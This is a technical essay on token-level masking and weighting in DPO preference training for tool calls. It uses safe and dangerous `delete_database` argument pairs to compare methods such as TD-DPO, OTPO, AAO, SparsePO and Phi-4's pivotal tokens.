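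*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) uses DPO pairs that contrast admitting a tool is missing with inventing a call, or a correct call with a needless refusal. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) makes refusal a tool, so the agent decides whether to refuse when it selects its next action. Both concern whether to act at all, not which argument to use. The tools in *SaFeR-ToolKit* are virtual steps in a model's reasoning about an image, so a wrong entry is never passed as an argument to a real system.

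## Is an explicit token mask then redundant?

Under plain DPO, a mask that removes the shared prefix from both calls is redundant, because the prefix's terms already cancel. The shared suffix doesn't cancel, so masking it changes the direction and size of the update. A mask can also do harm if it covers the token where the two calls diverge, which is easy to do by accident.

### Masking the shared prefix

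In the deletion calls, a mask on the prefix would remove at most the small differences that dropout or rounding leaves. It wouldn't keep the prefix's probabilities fixed, since training still changes the shared weights.

The mask has to cover the same tokens in both calls. If a bug masks only the rejected call, nothing offsets the chosen call's upward push on `delete_database`, and DPO trains the model to write it. Masking only the chosen call trains the model to avoid writing it.

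Masking the prefix does matter for losses that leave a gradient there. With a safe value of four tokens and a dangerous value of one, SimPO pushes the shared prefix's probability down, and a mask stops this. The developer then has to choose which lengths to divide by. Dividing by the full lengths, 32 and 29, leaves the argument's weight unchanged. Dividing by the number of tokens that remain, 12 and 9, makes each safe-value token count 2.7 times as much. It also increases the ratio between the two lengths, which weakens the protection of the suffix. In the output-layer model, the cosine threshold above which `true` loses probability in the safe call falls from 0.09 to 0.075.

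The likelihood terms in CPO and TAB-PO raise the probability of uncertain tokens in the chosen call, such as a recently renamed field. Masking the whole prefix would remove this useful correction. A developer who wants to keep it without reinforcing the decision to delete could exclude only `delete_database` from the likelihood term.

### Masking the shared suffix

Suppose partway through training the argument has contributed 5 to the margin and the suffix 8, with $\beta = 0.1$. Without a mask, the margin is 13 and the pair weight is $\sigma(-1.3)$, or 0.21. With the suffix masked, the margin is 5 and the pair weight is $\sigma(-0.5)$, or 0.38. The model has learned the same amount about the argument in both cases, but the argument's gradient is about 76% larger with the mask.

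*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* gives the general form. Let $k$ be the part of $\beta M_\theta$ that comes from the tokens a mask keeps, and $h$ the part from the tokens it removes. The mask changes the direction of a training step from

$$\sigma(-k-h)\,\nabla_\theta(k+h) \quad \text{to} \quad \sigma(-k)\,\nabla_\theta k$$

In the example $k$ is 0.5 and $h$ is 0.8. If other training had driven the suffix's contribution to −8 instead, the mask would reduce the pair weight from 0.57 to 0.38.

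Eight nearly certain JSON tokens probably won't add 8 to the margin, but a long database query could, and so could a second argument that depends on the environment, like `skip_backup`.

The stronger push isn't necessarily better. With the suffix masked, the whole margin has to come from the argument, so the model moves further from the reference model on those tokens before the pair weight shrinks. A developer who adds the mask may need fewer steps or a larger $\beta$ to limit this.

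### Cutting both calls after the argument

Ending both calls right after the argument gives the same loss without a mask. The model predicts each token from the text before it, so deleting later tokens doesn't change any earlier prediction. In the notation used for the cancellation, the margin of the shortened pair is

$$M_{\mathrm{cut}} = G(a^+ \mid x,p) - G(a^- \mid x,p)$$

This is also the margin with the suffix masked, whatever the parameters are, so the two versions of a dataset produce the same updates.

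The developer should cut the list of token IDs, not the text, because a tokenizer may merge the closing quotation mark with what comes next. The software also must not append an end-of-turn token to the shortened calls. If it does, DPO slowly raises the probability of ending the turn right after `staging`, in the middle of a string, which would break the JSON. In the output-layer model with a cosine of 0.9, an end-of-turn token with almost zero probability in both calls gains about 0.2 in log-probability per step in the safe call, in the units used for the suffix.

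The shared prefix can also move into the prompt. In the deletion pair, the prompt then ends with an opening quotation mark, and the two responses are one token each, `staging` and `production`.

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes an early large-scale use of pairs of this kind. Microsoft started with questions whose answers it could check. It sampled many continuations from different points in a model's answer to estimate the chance of success from each point, then searched for single tokens where that chance changed sharply, which it called pivotal tokens. Each pair used the question and the answer so far as the prompt, a token that raised the chance of success as the chosen response, and a token that lowered it as the rejected response. Microsoft argued that most tokens in a full-length pair only add noise. A correct answer can also contain tokens that made success less likely,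 and ordinary DPO would reinforce them.

Someone who writes a deletion pair by hand already knows which token matters and doesn't need to search for it. Likelihood displacement can still occur in the single-token format, as Razin and colleagues observed.

Step-DPO, a slightly earlier method, works with reasoning steps instead of tokens. Dutulescu and colleagues describe it as contrasting a correct and an incorrect continuation of the same correct prefix, which leaves the shared steps unpenalized. It needs a person or a strong model to find the first wrong step. Later agent projects did something similar with whole turns. Tang put the shared history in the prompt, and *Davinci-Tool* left later turns out of the loss.

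### Where a mask can miss the dangerous token

In the earlier pair, the safe call deletes `/srv/app/tmp` and the dangerous call deletes `/srv/app`. A developer might train only on the text between the quotation marks, which keeps `/srv`, `/app` and `/tmp` in the safe call and `/srv` and `/app` in the dangerous one. The first two tokens cancel, leaving only `/tmp`. The mask has removed the token where the dangerous call makes its mistake, which is the closing quotation mark that comes too early.

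Raising the probability of `/tmp` still lowers the quotation mark's probability, because the probabilities add up to 1, but the effect can be much weaker. The table shows the first change in the quotation mark's log-probability, in units of $\kappa$, assuming that training adjusts the logits directly and a third token has the remaining probability.

| Starting probabilities | Loss includes `/tmp` and the quotation mark | Loss includes only `/tmp` |
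|---|---|---|
| `/tmp` 0.3, quotation mark 0.6 | −0.70 | −0.44 |
| `/tmp` 0.9, quotation mark 0.001 | −1.90 | −0.08 |

The second row is more worrying because developers write these preference pairs mainly to prevent rare mistakes. When the model already avoids the mistake most of the time, the badly placed mask removes nearly all the remaining gradient against it.

The reverse problem arises when the dangerous value is longer. Suppose the safe refund is `"100"`, the dangerous one is `"1000"`, and the tokenizer splits numbers into digits. A mask that keeps only the text between the quotation marks keeps the extra zero in the dangerous call but drops the closing quotation mark in the safe call, so DPO only pushes down the extra zero. If the model assigns probability 0.3 to the closing mark after `100`, 0.1 to another zero and 0.6 to a decimal point, the full pair raises the closing mark's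 log-probability by 0.8. The masked pair lowers it by 0.06, because probability shifts to the decimal point. This is the squeezing effect again, which the chosen call would otherwise have offset.

Software that finds the edits automatically can make the same mistake. TD-DPO, which Lai and colleagues designed to give edited tokens more weight than shared ones, finds edits by repeatedly extracting the longest stretch of text that two replies have in common. On the two paths, it would label the closing quotation mark and braces as shared and `/tmp` as the only edit, leaving no edited token in the dangerous call. Lai and colleagues compared finding edits by character with finding them by token, and the results differed by one test reply out of 182. But their data were short Chinese therapy replies, where a closing quotation mark is unlikely to matter.

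A safer rule is to compare the two lists of token IDs from the left and keep every token from the first mismatch through the one that closes the value.

Masks based on frequency have a different problem, since they can remove the tokens where the two calls diverge. The method in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* masks every token type that makes up more than 0.2% of the response tokens in a sample of the training data. With Qwen2.5's tokenizer and a chat dataset, these include the quotation mark, the comma and the digits 0 to 5. If the refund amounts are plain numbers followed by a comma, the calls diverge at `,` and `0`, and the mask removes both.

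Recomputing the list on tool calls could make this worse. The two deletion calls have 58 tokens in total, so a value that occurs once in every pair makes up 1.7% of the response tokens. If `staging` appeared in more than about 12% of the pairs, it would cross the threshold, and the mask would delete the argument it was meant to isolate.

Confidence isn't a reliable guide either. ConfPO trains only on tokens to which the model assigns relatively low probability. In Lai and colleagues' data, the tokens that differed between replies had lower probabilities on average, 0.39 against 0.61 for shared tokens. But the tokens ConfPO would select matched the differing tokens with an F1 score of 0.63, compared with 0.59 for a random selection of the same size.

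### What happened when researchers masked shared tokens

Lai and colleagues compared a strict mask with several ways of reweighting tokens on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the last three rows of the table, shared tokens have half their usual weight and differing tokens have double, in one or both replies. The final column, which is not from their paper, gives the weight that would remain on a token in an identical prefix, as a multiple of DPO's weight.

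| Treatment of shared tokens | Non-sycophantic replies | Average output tokens | Left on an identical prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 86.81% | 17.76 | 0 |
| Masked in both replies | 87.91% | 9.32 | 0 |
| Down-weighted in the rejected reply only | 92.31% | 7.75 | +0.5 |
| Down-weighted in both replies | 90.11% | 11.00 | 0 |
| Down-weighted in the chosen reply only | 80.77% | 17.16 | −0.5 |

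Masking hardly changed the rate of non-sycophantic replies, with a difference from plain DPO of two replies out of 182. Its effect on length was much larger. The masked model's replies were about as long as before preference training, and only 0.45% of their four-token sequences were repeats, far below DPO's share. The gradient from an identical prefix cancels with or without a mask, so the improvement presumably comes from masking shared tokens after the replies diverge. This is some evidence that a suffix mask can help, although the replies in a training pair were much less alike than the two deletion calls.

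In the last three rows, performance is best with a prefix weight of +0.5, lower at 0 and lowest at −0.5. A net upward push on the shared text may have helped, and a net downward push may have hurt.

This reading is an inference from the algebra, and the experiment doesn't isolate the prefix. The same weights apply to shared tokens later in the replies, where they multiply the cosine threshold for a fall in the chosen reply by 2, 1 and 0.5, so an effect in either zone would produce the same ranking. Prefix weights also can't explain all the differences in length, because the three treatments with a leftover of 0 produced average lengths from 9.32 to 17.76 tokens.

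The researchers think shared tokens act as "contextual anchors" that keep the model stable. They note that the strict mask did worse than down-weighting shared tokens in the rejected reply only, and that it produced longer and more repetitive output. Scores also fell when they set the weight on shared tokens close to 0. The two accounts are compatible, since a small net upward push is one way shared text can anchor a model.

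Their explanation of the worst result is less convincing. They argue that reweighting the chosen reply tends to amplify gradients on shared, well-formed text. But with a weight of 0.5 on shared tokens, this variant halves the upward push on that text and leaves the downward push at full strength. In their measurements, the probabilities of shared tokens moved furthest from the starting model in this variant and least when only the rejected reply was reweighted, as we would expect from the algebra.

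### Should shared tokens count for more or for less?

Researchers who weight tokens disagree about how to treat text shared by both replies. Frequent-token masking removes much of it, and GAW-PO shrinks the penalty on rejected tokens whose gradients align with those of chosen replies. In *SparsePO*, Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024) had the model learn token weights during training, many of them zero. In *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (AAO), Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave less weight to "ambiguous" tokens, which have a close match in the other reply. In *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (OTPO), Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025) gave such tokens more weight. They argued that content found in both replies is more likely to answer the question, much as a majority vote is more likely to be right.

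| Method | Measure | DPO | Method's score | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent-token masking | AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B | 50.43% | 53.06% | best and worst of five sampled replies |
| GAW-PO | average of 11 benchmarks | 41.02 | 41.99 | general preference data |
| SparsePO | HumanEval, solved on first try | 14.61% | 14.15% and 14.39% (two versions) | working and failing programs |
| AAO | Arena-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B base | 26.0% | 41.0% | chat replies |
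| OTPO | AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B | 48.14% | 53.37% | best and worst of five sampled replies |

None of these pairs resembles two calls that differ in one argument. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are win rates adjusted for length, and they can't be compared between the two papers because the training settings differed.

Methods that treat shared text in opposite ways can both beat DPO, partly because they change other things too. OTPO also gives the two replies the same total weight. When Li and colleagues kept that feature but weighted all tokens within a reply equally, the win rate was 52.60%. Favoring similar tokens accounted for only 0.77 points of the 5.23-point gain.

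Dutulescu and colleagues ran a similar check on GAW-PO with $\beta$ at 0.002, a setting at which plain DPO lost almost all its performance. Their method averaged 47.82. Giving every rejected token the same weight of 0.489 scored 45.73, and random weights scored 44.46. Choosing the weights carefully helped, but simply weakening the rejected reply prevented most of the collapse. On an identical prefix, the uniform weight would leave an upward push of 0.51 times DPO's, nearly the same as in TD-DPO's best variant. (The smaller gain in the table is harder to interpret, because GAW-PO trained with a learning rate five times as high as DPO's.)

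For frequent-token masking, the choice of tokens clearly mattered, since masking 50 random kinds of token scored 50.18%, slightly below DPO. But the method worked only when the number of kinds masked was within a narrow range. Masking about 25 kinds of frequent token scored 48.15% and masking about 100 scored 42.70%, both worse than no mask.

AAO's large gain may also have more than one source. Li and colleagues added a loss term that rewards the chosen reply's log-probability, and if that term trains the model directly, it raises the probability of a shared prefix regardless of the token weights. When Dutulescu and colleagues tested AAO on their own data with fixed thresholds instead of learned ones, it averaged 40.52, below DPO's 41.02.

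In chat replies, a "shared" token is usually the same or a similar word in a different place, after different text. Li and colleagues themselves argue that when a token appears in similar contexts in both replies, its two gradients nearly cancel. In the shared prefix of two tool calls, the contexts are identical, so the gradients cancel exactly and reducing the tokens' weight has no effect.

Increasing the weight of the shared tokens could do harm in OTPO, where the total weight is fixed at the length of the shorter response. For each deletion call, that total would be 29. If the 28 shared tokens had a weight of 1.02 each, the argument would be left with 0.44, less than half its weight under DPO. Most of the extra weight would go to prefix tokens, whose gradients nearly cancel. Lai and colleagues' experiments suggest a related problem on closely matched pairs. When they told GPT-4.1 to make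 minimal edits instead of rewriting freely, OTPO's average output rose from 11.16 to 15.95 tokens and its repetition from 0.59% to 1.93%. Most of the other methods they tested produced shorter replies with the closer pairs.

Matching tokens without regard to context can also hide the mistake. Suppose an engineer wants to refresh the staging database with a copy of the production data. The safe call has `"source": "production"` and `"target": "staging"`, while the dangerous call swaps them and overwrites production. Every token in either call has an exact match in the other, so AAO would assign them all a weight of 0 and the preference loss would produce no gradient. This pair differs in two arguments instead of one, but a developer could easily write it.

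SparsePO's results on code are relevant because programs, like JSON, have strict syntax. When Christopoulou and colleagues trained a model to write positive movie reviews, about 80% of the learned reward weights were zero at the start of training, but far fewer were zero for code. They suggest that it is hard to tell which tokens make a program run, since almost any of them can break it. With a deletion pair, the developer already knows which token is responsible, so learning a mask would reveal little.

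GAW-PO's weights offer some support for focusing on the divergence point. In one rejected JSON answer, the model treated the gene ASS1 as a drug. The token `ASS`, which began the invented entry, had a high weight, while the `1` that completed the name had a low one. In other examples, Dutulescu and colleagues also found that the penalty was largest near the point where a response went wrong and smaller on text that followed naturally from the error.

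### Reasons to keep the suffix

The text after an argument can determine how much damage the argument does. DPO's direct push against `"confirm": true` after "production" is a second safeguard if the model has already chosen the wrong environment, and a suffix mask removes it. The masked pair also can't teach the model that deleting production without a backup is worse than deleting it with one.

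The labels can carry some of this information instead. The Phi-4 method labels a token as chosen or rejected based on what happens after it, even though the loss ignores the later text. A developer could likewise run both calls in a sandbox and label each call's environment by the outcome. This teaches the model which environment to choose, but not what to do after choosing the wrong one.

The suffix of an ordinary deletion pair teaches that lesson clumsily. It lowers `true` after "production" without comparing it with `false`, and part of the effect spills over to the safe call. A separate pair can make the comparison directly:

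```
{"name": "delete_database", "arguments": {"environment": "production", "confirm": false}}
{"name": "delete_database", "arguments": {"environment": "production", "confirm": true}}
```

Here the first call is the chosen one. Both calls contain `production` before they diverge, so under DPO the pair trains only what comes next and doesn't directly encourage the model to choose that environment. The developer can then mask the suffix in the original pair without losing the safeguard. If the loss included a likelihood term, the pair would also train the model to write `production`.
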